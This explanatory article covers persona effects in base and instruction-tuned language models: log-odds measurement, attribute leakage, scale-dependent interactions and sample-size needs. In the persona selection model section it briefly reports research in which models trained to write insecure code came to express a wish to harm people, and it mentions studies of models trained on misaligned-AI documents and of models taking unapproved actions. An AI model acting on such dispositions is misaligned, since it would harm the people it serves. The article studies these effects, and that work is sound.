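# Persona effects in base and instruction-tuned language models: single-attribute leakage and interaction effects

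## Personas, base models and instruction-tuned models

A persona prompt is an instruction to a language model to answer as a particular kind of person, such as a nurse in her fifties or a farmer who distrusts banks. Social scientists use these prompts to simulate survey respondents, and companies use them to set a chatbot's manner. Changing the person usually changes the answers. A persona effect is the change in a model's answer when one stated feature of the person changes and the rest of the prompt stays the same.

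Persona effects depend on the model as well as the prompt. A base model has learned only to predict how a text continues. An instruction-tuned model ("tuned model") starts as a base model and is then trained further to be an assistant that follows requests. Chatbots run on tuned models, so most people never use a base model. But a tuned model gets many of its abilities from its base model, including the ability to write as other people.

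### Predicting the next token

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. Laubrock (2026) explains in *Represented but misread* that a model has several dozen layers, each of which computes an internal state for every position in the text. A state can draw on earlier positions but not on later ones. The model uses the last layer's state at the last position to compute a probability for every possible next token. Software then picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

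Pretraining repeats this exercise across an enormous body of text. Nobody has to label anything, because the right answer is the token that came next in the original text. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports a pretraining run of up to 5.9 trillion tokens for the Olmo 3 family of models, whose makers published every stage of the training.

Much of that text has people in it, and what people write depends on who they are. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. Predicting the next sentence well requires taking into account that David wants the job and that Linda doesn't know this. They compare a base model to an author who must understand the characters, which they call personas, in order to write them. *Synthetic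 Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona more narrowly as the set of hidden characteristics, such as traits, values and style, that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have a single persona. Because those characteristics are stable, a model that infers them from the first few lines will predict the rest better.

A base model has no fixed voice. Given the opening of a sermon, it continues the sermon. It can also imitate an assistant passably well. Marks and colleagues describe an early method in which developers put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's request. The model was still only continuing a document, but the most likely continuation was a helpful reply.

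### What tuning adds

Developers rarely rely on prompting alone. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on pairs of a prompt and a good response. The training task is still next-token prediction, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make responses like the examples more probable.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's comparisons of responses to train a separate reward model, which can then score new responses. The language model generates responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Direct preference optimization (DPO) also starts from comparisons, each with one chosen and one rejected response, but doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on these pairs to raise the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected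 one. Many recent models also go through reinforcement learning in which a fixed rule scores the responses, for example by checking whether a sum is right.

The labels "base" and "instruct" can be misleading for Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately included instruction data and worked reasoning in the later part of the base model's training, so the base model has already seen some examples of what an assistant does. Olmo 3 Instruct is then trained with SFT, DPO and rule-based reinforcement learning. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), its own SFT stage follows a round of SFT on long reasoning that it shares with Olmo 3 Think.

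This matters for anyone who works with a checkpoint pair, which is a base model and a tuned model made from it. (A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved during training.) In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured persona effects in seven such pairs. For Olmo 3, they could compare the base model with the checkpoint after SFT, though two rounds of SFT separate them if the account above is right. For Llama 3.1, they had only the base model and the finished Instruct model, so a difference between the two could come from any stage of tuning.

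### One persona, two prompts

Zhou and colleagues wrote their persona prompts as forms for the model to complete. Here is an invented item in their layout:

> Persona: You are comfortable taking financial risks. Situation: A friend is opening a café and offers you a share in it. Which option would you choose? A. Put in half of your savings. B. Leave the money in the bank. Answer with only A or B. Answer:

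The prompt ends where the answer letter has to come next. Before it are four worked examples with the answers B, A, B and A, which show the pattern without favouring either letter. Examples like these help a base model because a question on a web page can be followed by almost anything, including another question. The persona could equally be written as a biography, or as an interview transcript that stops before the next reply.

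A tuned model usually gets the same persona description through a chat template, a set of fixed markers that show where each part of a conversation begins and who is speaking. One marker opens the system message, which holds the developer's standing instruction and here would read: "You are comfortable taking financial risks. Answer as this person would." The café question follows as the user's message. A last marker opens the assistant's turn, where the model starts to write. *Persona Learning from Feedback for Personalized AI Assistants* (2026) uses the chat template of a tuned Qwen3 model with ready-made persona descriptions, one of which begins "You're warm and relaxed".

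Without the chat template, a tuned model can behave much like a base model. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the template's markers. The model continued the text as though it were a field in a programming notebook's file, rather than writing a poem. Laubrock cites work suggesting that much of what chat tuning adds is concentrated at these markers, which lie between the user's text and the answer.

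It also helps to distinguish the system prompt that requests a persona from the pattern of behaviour the model then shows, as *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) does. The distinction matters in practice for that work because it aims to produce models in which the request no longer succeeds.

### Log odds

Suppose that the base model, at the end of the café form, gives "A" a probability of 0.60 and "B" a probability of 0.30. The remaining 0.10 goes to other tokens. The log odds of A against B are the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two:

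ln(0.60 / 0.30) = ln 2 ≈ 0.69

Log odds of zero would mean that the two answers are equally likely, and a negative value would mean that B is more likely. If we change the first line to "You avoid financial risks" and leave the rest alone, the probabilities might become 0.20 for A and 0.60 for B. The log odds are then ln(0.20 / 0.60) ≈ −1.10, and the persona effect is the difference between the two log odds, 0.69 − (−1.10) ≈ 1.79. In plain odds, A went from 2 to 1 in favour to 3 to 1 against, a sixfold change.

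Zhou and colleagues measure their persona effects in log odds, which are harder to read than percentage points but don't compress effects near 0% and 100%. An increase of one unit in log odds raises a probability of 50% to 73%, but a probability of 95% only to 98%. They caution that the probabilities of the first token can differ from what the model writes when it answers freely.

In a study by Laubrock, six base models and their tuned versions judged whether a person or an AI had written a German text, given a prompt that stated how common each kind was. The base models shifted their log odds less than the stated figure warranted, while most of the tuned models shifted theirs more than it warranted. A persona attribute is also a fact stated in the prompt, so tuning may change how much the attribute affects the answer even when tuning teaches the model nothing new about the subject.

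### The persona selection model

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic propose what they call the persona selection model. On this view, a base model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones, and the AI systems in films and novels. Tuning then selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it, so someone who uses a chatbot is mainly dealing with that character. The idea is older than its name, and they don't claim it as their own.

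Some of the evidence comes from narrow training that has unexpectedly broad effects. Models trained to insert security holes into code unasked also begin to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues argue that a malicious person might write such code, so the training makes the Assistant more like a malicious person in general. If the training prompts explicitly request insecure code, writing it shows only obedience, and the broad change does not appear.

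Their essay is mostly about the Assistant, but the view has consequences for assigned personas. A system message about a risk-taker should call up a character that the base model could already play, so most persona effects in a tuned model should have a counterpart in its base model. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured activation directions for the Assistant in *The Assistant Axis* and concluded that tuning ties a model to this character only loosely. This would explain why a line or two of text can move the model to another character.

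Giving a model one attribute will therefore also affect its answers on unrelated topics. In ordinary text, people who like financial risk probably differ from cautious people in age, politics and taste. A model that infers a whole person from one line will carry some of these differences into questions that have nothing to do with money, and there is no reason to expect this only after instruction tuning.

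The task may also matter. *R²A* (2026) builds on the persona selection model and splits the process into two steps. The model first settles on a persona state based on the task and the persona text, then produces its output based on the task and that state. The probability of an output is the sum, over all possible states, of the probability of the state times the probability of the output in that state. Both probabilities depend on the task, so the same line about risk could lead the model to a somewhat different persona for a moral question than for an investment.

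The Assistant can also influence other characters. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message in which a user said they would ask for help with a dice problem if a coin came up heads, or with poisoning a city's water if it came up tails. The message stopped just before the result. The model continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, although it was completing the user's words rather than the Assistant's. Over many variants of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%. One explanation they offer is "persona leakage", in which the Assistant's traits become more prominent in everything the model writes. If so, a risk-taker played by a tuned model would share some of the Assistant's traits. They also list other explanations, including that the network itself has acquired preferences like the Assistant's, and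 the experiment doesn't show which is correct.

It is still an open question how complete the persona selection model is, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge. The answer depends largely on whether tuning only draws out what was already in the base model. They cite one study in which models struggled to learn unfamiliar ciphers through tuning, and another in which small models seem to have learned to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

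*Whether, Not Which*, a 2026 study, provides supporting evidence from models' internal states. Simple classifiers applied to these states detected emotional content equally well in base and tuned models. This evidence is limited because a model can represent something without using it. Laubrock found that similar classifiers could identify the truth of negated statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models' answers did not reflect it until after tuning. A base model that shows no persona effect in its answers may therefore still represent the persona.

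*Story Imprinting* (2026) trained an instruction-tuned model, Kimi-K2.6, on short stories about helpful and dismissive human characters. When told not to do something, the helpful characters began to talk about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. A control run swapped the two animals. In ordinary chats after training, the Assistant showed the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of conversations and the dismissive characters' habit in about 10%. When a system prompt made the model dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one. The pattern largely held in a base model too.

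Hardly anyone in the pretraining text changes the subject to bees when told "don't", so tuning can't simply have selected an existing persona who does. The flip is a reason for caution with persona prompts in particular, because an instruction about tone also introduced a habit logically unrelated to tone.

It is also unclear how well characters from earlier training survive later stages. Marks and colleagues recommend adding stories of well-behaved AIs to the training data, and cite an experiment in which such descriptions improved the finished assistant. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AIs made a model behave worse in situations close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear after reasoning training. Findings from lightly tuned models may therefore not apply to heavily tuned ones.

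### When a persona changes an answer

A researcher working with a tuned model might change the persona from a cautious person to a risk-taker and find that the answer to the café question changes, as expected. She might then find that the answer also changes on an item like those Zhou and colleagues used, such as a choice between joining a neighbourhood clean-up and visiting an exhibition.

If describing a person as a risk-taker also changes the leisure activities an instruction-tuned model gives them, testing the base model can help show where the link came from. If the base model shifts in the same way, the link probably came from the pretraining text. If it doesn't, tuning either created the link or brought it out. Whether the shift is a problem depends on the model's use. A novelist may want a risk-taker with matching tastes, but a pollster who varied one attribute to isolate its effect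 would not. The shift may also hold only for this prompt. It could grow, vanish or reverse if the person came from another country, or if the question asked for a moral judgment instead of a plan for Saturday. The only way to find out is to vary those parts of the prompt too.

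## Telling a single-attribute effect from an interaction

If a risk-taker persona makes a model more likely to choose a red phone case, one attribute has leaked into an unrelated answer. If the shift is much larger for an Indian persona than for an American one, there is also an interaction between risk-taking and country. The main difficulty is choosing a scale, because the same answers can show an interaction in probabilities but none in log odds.

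### Changing one attribute

Zhou and colleagues write the persona effect as a paired contrast between two values of an attribute. With z for the log odds of answer A over answer B, it is

d = z(question, value 1) − z(question, value 2)

In the café example, d was about 1.79 between the risk-taker and the cautious person. Both terms in the difference contain the same question, so anything that raises z equally for every persona, such as a general tendency towards the first option, cancels out.

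For the many attributes with more than two values, Zhou and colleagues compute d for every pair of values and average over the pairs, so that an attribute with many values doesn't count more than one with two.

A researcher has to decide which answers an attribute is supposed to affect. These are the target answers, and all others are non-target answers. First-order leakage is d on a non-target answer when only one attribute has changed. If replacing "cautious" with "risk-seeking" raises the log odds of a red phone case over a black one by 0.3, the leakage on that question is 0.3. The sign depends on which colour the researcher labelled A, so signed values from many unrelated questions could average to near zero even if every answer moved. Averaging absolute or squared values is safer.

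Which answers count as target or non-target is a matter of judgement. Risk tolerance is clearly relevant to choosing investments, probably to choosing holidays, and arguably to choosing phone cases. It is better to decide before looking at the answers, because a researcher who has seen a surprising shift can usually find a reason to have expected it.

### Changing two things at once

An interaction needs at least four prompts. Let X stand for a risk-seeking persona instead of a cautious one, and Y for a persona who lives in India instead of the United States. Here are some invented log odds for the red phone case:

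| | United States | India |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | −0.5 (baseline) | −0.1 (Y) |
| Risk-seeking | −0.2 (X) | 0.6 (XY) |

The interaction is a difference of differences:

z(XY) − z(X) − z(Y) + z(baseline) = 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.4

Risk appetite leaks into the answer, shifting it by 0.3 for the American persona and by 0.7 for the Indian one, a difference of 0.4. Country shifts the answer by 0.4 for a cautious persona and by 0.8 for a risk-seeking one, which is also a difference of 0.4. If the two effects had simply added up, the risk-seeking Indian persona's answer would have been 0.2.

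Some researchers subtract averages instead of a baseline cell. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, take a cell's value, subtract its row and column averages, and add back the overall average. In a balanced two-by-two table, the result is always a quarter the size of the difference of differences, so the interaction above would be 0.1. Both measures are zero in the same cases, but their sizes are comparable across papers only after conversion.

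Rahul and colleagues found that audits of bias in language models often report an "intersectional" effect whenever a combination of identities fares worse than each identity alone, but adding the separate effects is enough to produce that result. In their example, a model rates a woman three points higher on anxiety than a Hindu man, and a Muslim four points higher on depression. A Muslim woman with both shifts is five points away from the Hindu man (by Pythagoras, since the shifts are on different scales). This is further than either shift alone would put her, even though the two attributes don't interact.

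One test of how much the choice of criterion matters used 150 artificial datasets with every interaction removed, each containing 738 pairs of identities. The usual criterion, with the usual significance test, flagged an average of 66.1 pairs per dataset, while a test against the additive prediction flagged 0.09. On real answers from 13 open models, the usual criterion flagged 7.1% of pairs even with a better significance test, compared with 3.0% for the additive one.

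It helps to separate three kinds of interaction, because they answer different questions about a persona.

The table shows an attribute-by-attribute interaction, in which the effect of one of a person's attributes depends on another attribute of the same person.

In an attribute-by-task interaction, the attribute's effect depends on the question or the kind of judgement it calls for. The interaction is d on one task minus d on another, so it would be zero if the attribute moved every answer equally. This kind of interaction is often desirable, because an attribute that moved only its target answers would have a large one. The subtraction only makes sense if A means something comparable in both tasks. Otherwise, only the sizes of the effects can be compared.

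The interaction between an attribute and training stage is d in the tuned model minus d in its base model, measured on the same question. A claim that instruction tuning increased leakage is therefore a claim about this interaction.

### When tuning multiplies every effect

Suppose that in a base model, changing "cautious" to "risk-seeking" shifts an investment answer by 0.8 and the phone-case answer by 0.3. In the tuned model made from it, the shifts are 2.4 and 0.9. Both shifts have tripled, so the 0.6 rise in leakage doesn't by itself show that tuning made the model worse at keeping risk appetite out of unrelated answers.

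But the target effect has grown as well. The ratio of leakage to target effect is 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 in the base model and 0.9 / 2.4 = 0.375 in the tuned one. A single multiplier of 3, which Zhou and colleagues would call a gain, turns both base effects into both tuned effects. The following table adds two other tuned models that could have come from the same base model:

| Tuned model | Investment | Phone case | Amount added | Gain | Leakage ratio |
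|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same gain | 2.4 | 0.9 | 1.6 and 0.6 | 3 and 3 | 0.375 |
| Same amount added | 2.4 | 1.9 | 1.6 and 1.6 | 3 and 6.3 | 0.79 |
| Leakage unchanged | 2.4 | 0.3 | 1.6 and 0 | 3 and 1 | 0.125 |

On the additive reading, an interaction is a difference between amounts, so the "same gain" model has an attribute-by-stage interaction of 1.6 on the investment and 0.6 on the phone case. It also has a three-way interaction between attribute, task and stage, because tuning added 1.0 more to the effect on the investment than to the effect on the phone case. On the multiplicative reading, an interaction is a difference between ratios. The attribute-by-stage interaction remains, but tuning tripled the effect of risk appetite on both questions, so there is no sign that the effect of tuning depended on the task.

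The two readings are reversed for the "same amount added" model. Its additive three-way interaction is zero, but leakage rises from about a third of the target effect to about four fifths. In the "leakage unchanged" model, tuning has no additive effect on the phone-case shift, but on the multiplicative reading it makes the persona more selective.

Which reading is better depends on the question. Suppose the cautious persona chooses red half of the time in both models, while the risk-seeking persona chooses red 57% of the time in the base model and 71% in the "same gain" model. A pollster who runs the tuned model will see more leakage in her data, so the additive answer is the useful one for her. Someone who wants to know whether tuning rearranged the links between attributes and answers should look at the ratios, because a uniform gain does not change them.

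A uniform gain can also come from the temperature, a number by which sampling software can divide all token scores before turning them into probabilities. A temperature of one third triples every log odds, and therefore every persona effect. Zhou and colleagues prove that such a uniform change can't create evidence for gains that differ between attributes or tasks, provided the gains are refitted afterwards.

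Multiplicative gains can't represent an effect that tuning creates from nothing, as Zhou and colleagues acknowledge, because any multiple of zero is still zero. If the base effect is close to zero, a little noise produces an enormous gain. When the base model's leakage is tiny, it is therefore safer to report the leakage in both models than the ratio between them.

They also use a multiplicative comparison for interactions between attributes. In one experiment they paired a country with a preference that was either relevant or irrelevant to the question. They took the logarithm of the ratio between the typical sizes of the country effect in the two cases, and checked how it changed from the base to the tuned model. If tuning doubled every country effect, this number would stay the same.

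### How a ceiling creates an interaction

Additive and multiplicative readings can disagree about the same log odds. Log odds and probabilities can also disagree about the same answers.

Take two attributes that each add 2 to the log odds of A, from a baseline of 0. With both attributes present, the log odds are 4, which is exactly what addition predicts. The four probabilities are 0.500, 0.881, 0.881 and 0.982, and the difference of differences is

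0.982 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.500 ≈ −0.28

In probabilities, there seems to be a strong negative interaction of 28 percentage points. Each attribute alone raises the probability by 38 points, and once one of them is present, the other adds only 10. All of this comes from the ceiling at 100%, as becomes clear when the same two attributes start from a lower baseline:

| Baseline log odds | Four probabilities | Interaction in log odds | Interaction in probability |
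|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.881, 0.982 | 0 | −0.28 |
| −2 | 0.119, 0.500, 0.500, 0.881 | 0 | 0 |
| −4 | 0.018, 0.119, 0.119, 0.500 | 0 | +0.28 |

The attributes have the same effect in every row. Only the baseline differs, possibly because of something as trivial as the wording of option B.

Conversely, probabilities of 0.5, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9 are additive but have an interaction of +0.50 in log odds. The interaction can even have opposite signs on the two scales, as Uri Simonsohn explained in *Interactions in Logit Regressions* (2017), a post on the research methods blog Data Colada. If the pair of attributes in the first row had reached log odds of 4.5 instead of 4, the interaction would have been +0.5 in log odds but −0.27 in probability.

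*Marginal effects for the stochastic actor-oriented model* (2026), a paper on the statistics of social networks, distinguishes "conceptual" from "mechanical" interactions. In a conceptual interaction, the factors modify each other in the underlying model. A mechanical interaction appears in the probabilities only because the curve from log odds to probability is steeper in some places than in others. All of the interactions in the table above are mechanical.

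Rating scales are another source of mechanical interactions. Suppose that a model's underlying rating is 3.0 and that two attributes add 0.4 each. If answers are rounded to whole points, either attribute alone leaves the answer at 3, but both together give 3.8, which rounds to 4. The attributes therefore appear to interact, although their underlying effects are additive. When Rahul and colleagues rounded the answers in their artificial datasets to the points of a questionnaire, even their own method gave false positives in 20% of the datasets.

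### Removable interactions

Psychologists had this argument long before language models existed. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, considered a memory experiment in which people forget faster in one condition than in another, as measured by the probability of a correct answer. The experimenter cares about the quality of the stored information, but nobody knows exactly how quality translates into correct answers. Loftus drew four plausible curves relating the two. With two of them, the interaction in quality was the same as in the probabilities; with the third it vanished, and with the fourth it reversed.

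An interaction is removable if some order-preserving change of scale makes it disappear. Loftus showed that an interaction is removable unless it crosses over, meaning that the order of one factor's levels depends on the level of the other factor. Suppose a risk-seeking persona chooses red more often than a cautious one when both are American. If it chooses red less often when both are Indian, no such change of scale can remove the interaction. If it still chooses red more often when both are Indian, but by a larger margin, the right change of scale will make the margins equal.

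Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011), in *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, give an example from driving. Over 100 kilometres, speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Both increases are 10 km/h, so there is a large interaction when the effect is measured in travel time but none when it is measured in speed. Wagenmakers and colleagues also found that experimental psychologists were still largely unaware of this problem 33 years after Loftus described it.

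Many researchers watch for floor and ceiling effects, but Wagenmakers and colleagues regard these as only the most visible case in which a conclusion about an interaction depends on the measurement scale. With reaction times, for example, this can happen even though no participant is near a floor or ceiling.

Language models are easier to study than people in one respect. A researcher who reads the probabilities of two answers directly knows the exact curve that links them to log odds, so Loftus's worry about an unknown curve doesn't apply. She can compute and report the interaction on both scales, but she still has to decide which scale bears on her question.

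Log odds are the natural scale for measuring how much an attribute pushes a model towards an answer. The network computes a score for each token, and the log odds of A over B are the difference between their scores. The effects of attributes don't necessarily add up on this scale, but it has no floor or ceiling. *Propensity Inference* (2026), which measures what makes models take unapproved actions, also argues for using log odds. A change from 1% to 5% and a change from 50% to 54% are both four percentage points, but the first makes the behaviour five times as common.

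Probabilities are better for predicting what will happen in use. A simulated survey reports percentages, so if a second attribute barely changes them because the first has already brought them close to 100%, that matters to the survey's readers, even though it is a ceiling effect.

The sign of a persona effect on a single question doesn't depend on the scale. If value 1 makes A more likely than value 2 does, it also gives A higher log odds. Loftus makes the same point about simple effects in general. Leakage is therefore easier to establish than an interaction. If an attribute shifts an unrelated answer, it does so on every scale, but a claim that it shifts the answer more for some personas than for others needs a stated scale, unless the effect changes direction.

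Log odds don't remove every ceiling. For instance, a few faulty answer keys in a benchmark keep even a perfect model below 100%, and the usual conversion doesn't account for that. One check is to drop the conditions close to the limit and estimate the interaction again. *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* (2026) does this for models' accuracy on mathematics problems in many languages, where a quarter of the combinations of model and language were above 90%. Removing the saturated combinations changed the estimated interaction between a model's size and how well resourced the language was from −0.265 to −0.188. This suggests that the ceiling accounted for a quarter to a third of the original estimate and that the rest was real.

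### Why interactions need more data

Even on the right scale, an interaction is harder to measure than a single effect. Gelman (2018) derives the 16 in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* from an arithmetic step and an assumption.

The arithmetic concerns the standard error, which is the typical amount by which an estimate misses the true value because of noise. Take N measurements, spread equally over the four cells of a two-by-two design, each with noise of standard deviation σ. The main effect of an attribute is its average effect over both levels of the other factor. It compares one half of the data with the other half, and each half has an average with variance σ²/(N/2). The standard error is therefore

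√(2σ²/N + 2σ²/N) = 2σ/√N

The interaction adds and subtracts four cell averages, each with variance σ²/(N/4), so its standard error is

√(4 × 4σ²/N) = 4σ/√N

The standard error of the interaction estimate is twice that of the main effect. Suppose the interaction is also half the size of the main effect, as when an attribute shifts the answer by 25 for one group and by 15 for another (a main effect of 20 and an interaction of 10). The ratio of effect to standard error is then a quarter as large for the interaction. Standard errors shrink with the square root of N, so matching the main effect's ratio takes 4² = 16 times the data.

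Gelman considers a study with an 80% chance of detecting its main effect at the usual significance level. With the same sample size, the chance of detecting an interaction half as large is 10%. The interactions that do reach significance are overestimated by a factor of more than three on average, because an estimate has to be much larger than the true effect to cross the threshold.

The factor of 16 depends on the assumed size of the interaction. Gelman goes through other cases in a follow-up under the same title, *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023). With effects of 30 and 10, the interaction is as large as the main effect and needs four times the data. With effects of 40 and 0, the interaction is twice the main effect and needs no extra data, though the average of 40 and 0 isn't of much interest.

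How much data an interaction requires also depends on the effect it is compared with. Persona studies often measure an attribute's effect at one fixed baseline, for instance the effect of risk appetite among Americans only. In a two-by-two design, this effect uses half of the data, so its standard error is √2 times that of the main effect. An interaction half as large as this baseline effect would need eight times the data to be detected with the same power.

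In persona experiments, unlike surveys of people, the same question can go to all four personas. The general appeal of answer A then cancels within each question, which makes both standard errors smaller. The ratio between them stays at two, as long as the remaining noise is independent from prompt to prompt. Repeating a question many times doesn't help much. When log odds are read directly from the model, a repeat gives the same number again. The noise that matters comes from the choice of questions and wording, so reducing it requires writing new ones.

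A common but mistaken shortcut is to compare whether leakage is statistically significant in each model, instead of collecting the larger sample needed to test the difference. Suppose leakage is 0.5 in a tuned model and 0.3 in its base model, each with a standard error of 0.2. Only the tuned model's leakage is significant, but the difference is 0.2, with a standard error of about 0.28 if the errors are independent, which is no evidence that tuning changed the leakage. An undated Data Colada post lists this mistake among the likely reasons why so many underpowered studies of interactions seem to have worked. According to the post, if a simple comparison needs 100 people, showing that some condition reduces the effect by 70% takes 800.

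### Full factorial designs

A full factorial design tests every combination of factor levels. It is the most direct way to measure interactions because it includes every cell used in the formula. Weber, Bruni and Hupkes (2023) ran an early one on language models in *Mind the instructions*, with 1,536 setups that varied the prompt, the model's size and whether it was instruction-tuned. They measured accuracy on a reasoning task rather than persona effects, but their reason for testing combinations also applies to personas. A factor that helps in one setting and hurts in another can matter a great deal even if its average effect is near zero.

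*Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (Jadhav, La Placa and colleagues, 2026) crossed three output formats, three personas (none, a generic developer and a senior Python expert) and three levels of urgency, and counted how many of 164 programming problems each model solved. On average, the persona changed the share of problems solved by less than 1.7 percentage points in each of the four standard models. But when JSON output, the expert persona and moderate urgency were combined, GPT-4o-mini solved 73.2% of the problems, whereas adding up the separate effects predicted 85.4%.

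With no constraints, the model solved 73.8%, so the combination did little harm compared with a plain prompt. But it cancelled the improvements that JSON and urgency had each brought separately. Jadhav and colleagues call the 12.2-point shortfall a three-way interaction, but they subtract only the three single effects. The shortfall therefore also includes the interactions between each pair of factors, and it can't be attributed to the persona without a further breakdown.

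Jadhav and colleagues also found a ceiling effect in o3-mini, a reasoning model they left out of the interaction analysis. It solved 59.8% of the problems without constraints, and single factors each raised this by 20 to 30 percentage points. Adding three such effects to the baseline would give a predicted success rate of at least 119.8%.

*Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), which repeats classic psychology experiments on language models, is the clearest persona example. It crosses three factors. The prompt either names the experiment or presents it as a routine task (label), the material is either from the textbook version or newly invented with the same structure (domain), and the persona is absent, highly agreeable or disagreeable. This makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells, each with 20 random seeds and 8 to 12 items. The published data contain 41,904 trials over seven experiments.

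One of these is Asch's conformity experiment, in which several people give the same obviously wrong answer before the participant's turn. The model gpt-oss-120B went along with the group at the following rates when the prompt named the experiment:

| | Textbook task | Invented task |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 83.3% | 39.2% |
| Agreeable persona | 96.7% | 85.8% |
| Persona effect in percentage points | 13.4 | 46.6 |
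| Persona effect in log odds | 1.8 | 2.2 |

In percentage points, the agreeable persona's effect is more than three times as large on the invented task as on the textbook one, which gives an attribute-by-task interaction of 33 points. In log odds, the interaction is about 0.5. With 120 trials per cell, its standard error would be about 0.65 even if every trial were independent, so the interaction could easily be zero. The persona may well have the same effect on both tasks in log odds, but a smaller one in percentage points on the textbook task because rates there are closer to 0% or 100%.

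Another of Bose's results is a crossover interaction between persona and framing, so no change of scale can remove it. In the framing experiment, a participant chooses between a sure outcome and a gamble, and the prompt describes the same outcomes either as gains or as losses. When the prompt named the experiment, used the textbook scenario and gave no persona, the model chose the sure outcome 99.4% of the time for gains and 37.5% for losses. With the disagreeable persona, the order reversed, and the model chose the sure outcome 31.9 percentage points less often for gains than for losses.

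Refusals show the same pattern for label and domain. In one experiment, the model had to divide points between two arbitrary groups, and without a persona it sometimes declined. Naming the experiment raised the refusal rate from 14.4% to 23.8% for the textbook groups and lowered it from 19.4% to 10.0% for the invented ones. These changes cancel out, so a study that varied only the label and pooled the two kinds of groups would have found no average effect, which is the problem Weber and colleagues warned about.

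A ceiling can hide an interaction as well as create one. In an experiment on returning favours, the agreeable persona complied with a costly request 100% of the time and the disagreeable one about 0% of the time, whether or not the other party had done the model a favour first. With compliance at these extremes, the experiment can't detect an effect of the favour for either persona. Bose calls this persona dominance and left the experiment out of the main results.

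Many of the 41,904 trials share a seed or an item, so they are not independent, and Bose did not run an analysis that allows for this. The framing experiment has only one scenario per domain, so a difference between domains may only be a difference between two particular scenarios. The study also has no base model, so we can't tell from it whether instruction tuning produced the persona interactions it found, which are between attribute and task or between attribute and label.

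Bose's most important warning is about the wording of the personas. The agreeable persona "values group harmony highly" and the disagreeable one is "comfortable disagreeing with others". In a conformity experiment, these phrases come close to telling the model whether to conform. Bose therefore attributes the results to these two sentences, not to agreeableness as a trait.

This affects what counts as leakage. After a sentence about disagreeing with others, conformity is a target answer, so a large shift in it shows only that the model is following the sentence. Neither sentence mentions gambles, so the reversal in the framing experiment is a better candidate for leakage, though a model might take "skeptical" as a hint to reject whatever option looks expected. Bose has specified a version that describes the personas through their behaviour instead, but has not yet run it.

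## Persona attributes that shift unrelated answers

Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control*, first tested eight tuned models for leakage, using only the providers' interfaces. They gave each model a cautious five-part user profile, then added a clause saying that the user favours uncertain outcomes with possible gains. With the clause, all eight models chose the bolder option more often on 16 everyday questions, such as which wallpaper or notification sound to use. The increase averaged 43 percentage points and ranged from 10 to 80.

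Some attributes leak far less than others. Ren and colleagues compared risk-seeking, punctual and detail-oriented personas in GPT-5.5 and Kimi-K2.6, using seven-point ratings of style, tone and sound. The risk-seeking persona's ratings fell outside the middle three points 99% of the time, compared with 12% for the other two. Adding a persona is therefore not enough on its own to produce the effect.

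### Three ways to describe the other attribute

Ren and colleagues then tested whether more information about the person stops this leakage. They used open models with 9 to 32 billion parameters, whose answer probabilities they could read directly. One question offers two phone cases with the same price and fit, one in vivid tangerine and one in muted pewter. A risk-seeking and a cautious persona both answer it under three conditions. In the unstated condition, the prompt describes only the user's attitude to risk. The directional condition adds a definite taste, such as a strong preference for muted finishes. The neutral condition adds that the user "has no consistent leaning in colour saturation".

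The directional condition is easy to pass because a model that picks the preferred colour gives the same answer for both personas. A neutral statement gives the model no preferred colour to pick. A neutral user may still favour one colour, for example by choosing the pewter case 80% of the time, as long as the rate is the same for the risk-taker and the cautious user.

The measure is total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two probability distributions. With only two options, it reduces to

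TV = |P(A | risk-seeking) − P(A | cautious)|

If the risk-seeking persona picks tangerine with a probability of 0.70 and the cautious one with a probability of 0.45, TV is 0.25. This is the size of the persona effect in probabilities, regardless of its direction. Ren and colleagues compute TV separately for each order of the options and each set of answer codes before averaging, so that opposite shifts don't cancel out. They count a question as shifted if TV is above 0.15.

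A model that ignored the persona would have a TV of zero, which would look like perfect control. The study therefore also includes target questions, such as a choice between a region with variable sales and one with stable sales. Retention is the persona effect on these questions when the prompt includes a directional or neutral statement about the other attribute, divided by the effect when the prompt does not state the other attribute. Ren and colleagues require retention of at least 0.90.

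### The neutrality gap

The main test used 477 "held-out worlds" that the researchers set aside while choosing their prompts. Each world combines a question with randomly drawn values for its options, under rules that make the target attribute irrelevant to the non-target choice. When the prompt stated a strong preference in either direction, the non-target choice shifted in 0 to 3.6% of worlds, depending on the model, compared with 37.7% to 76.3% when the prompt stated neutrality. Ren and colleagues call this difference the neutrality gap. Retention under neutrality was close to 1 in every model, so the persona kept nearly all of its effect on the questions it was meant to influence.

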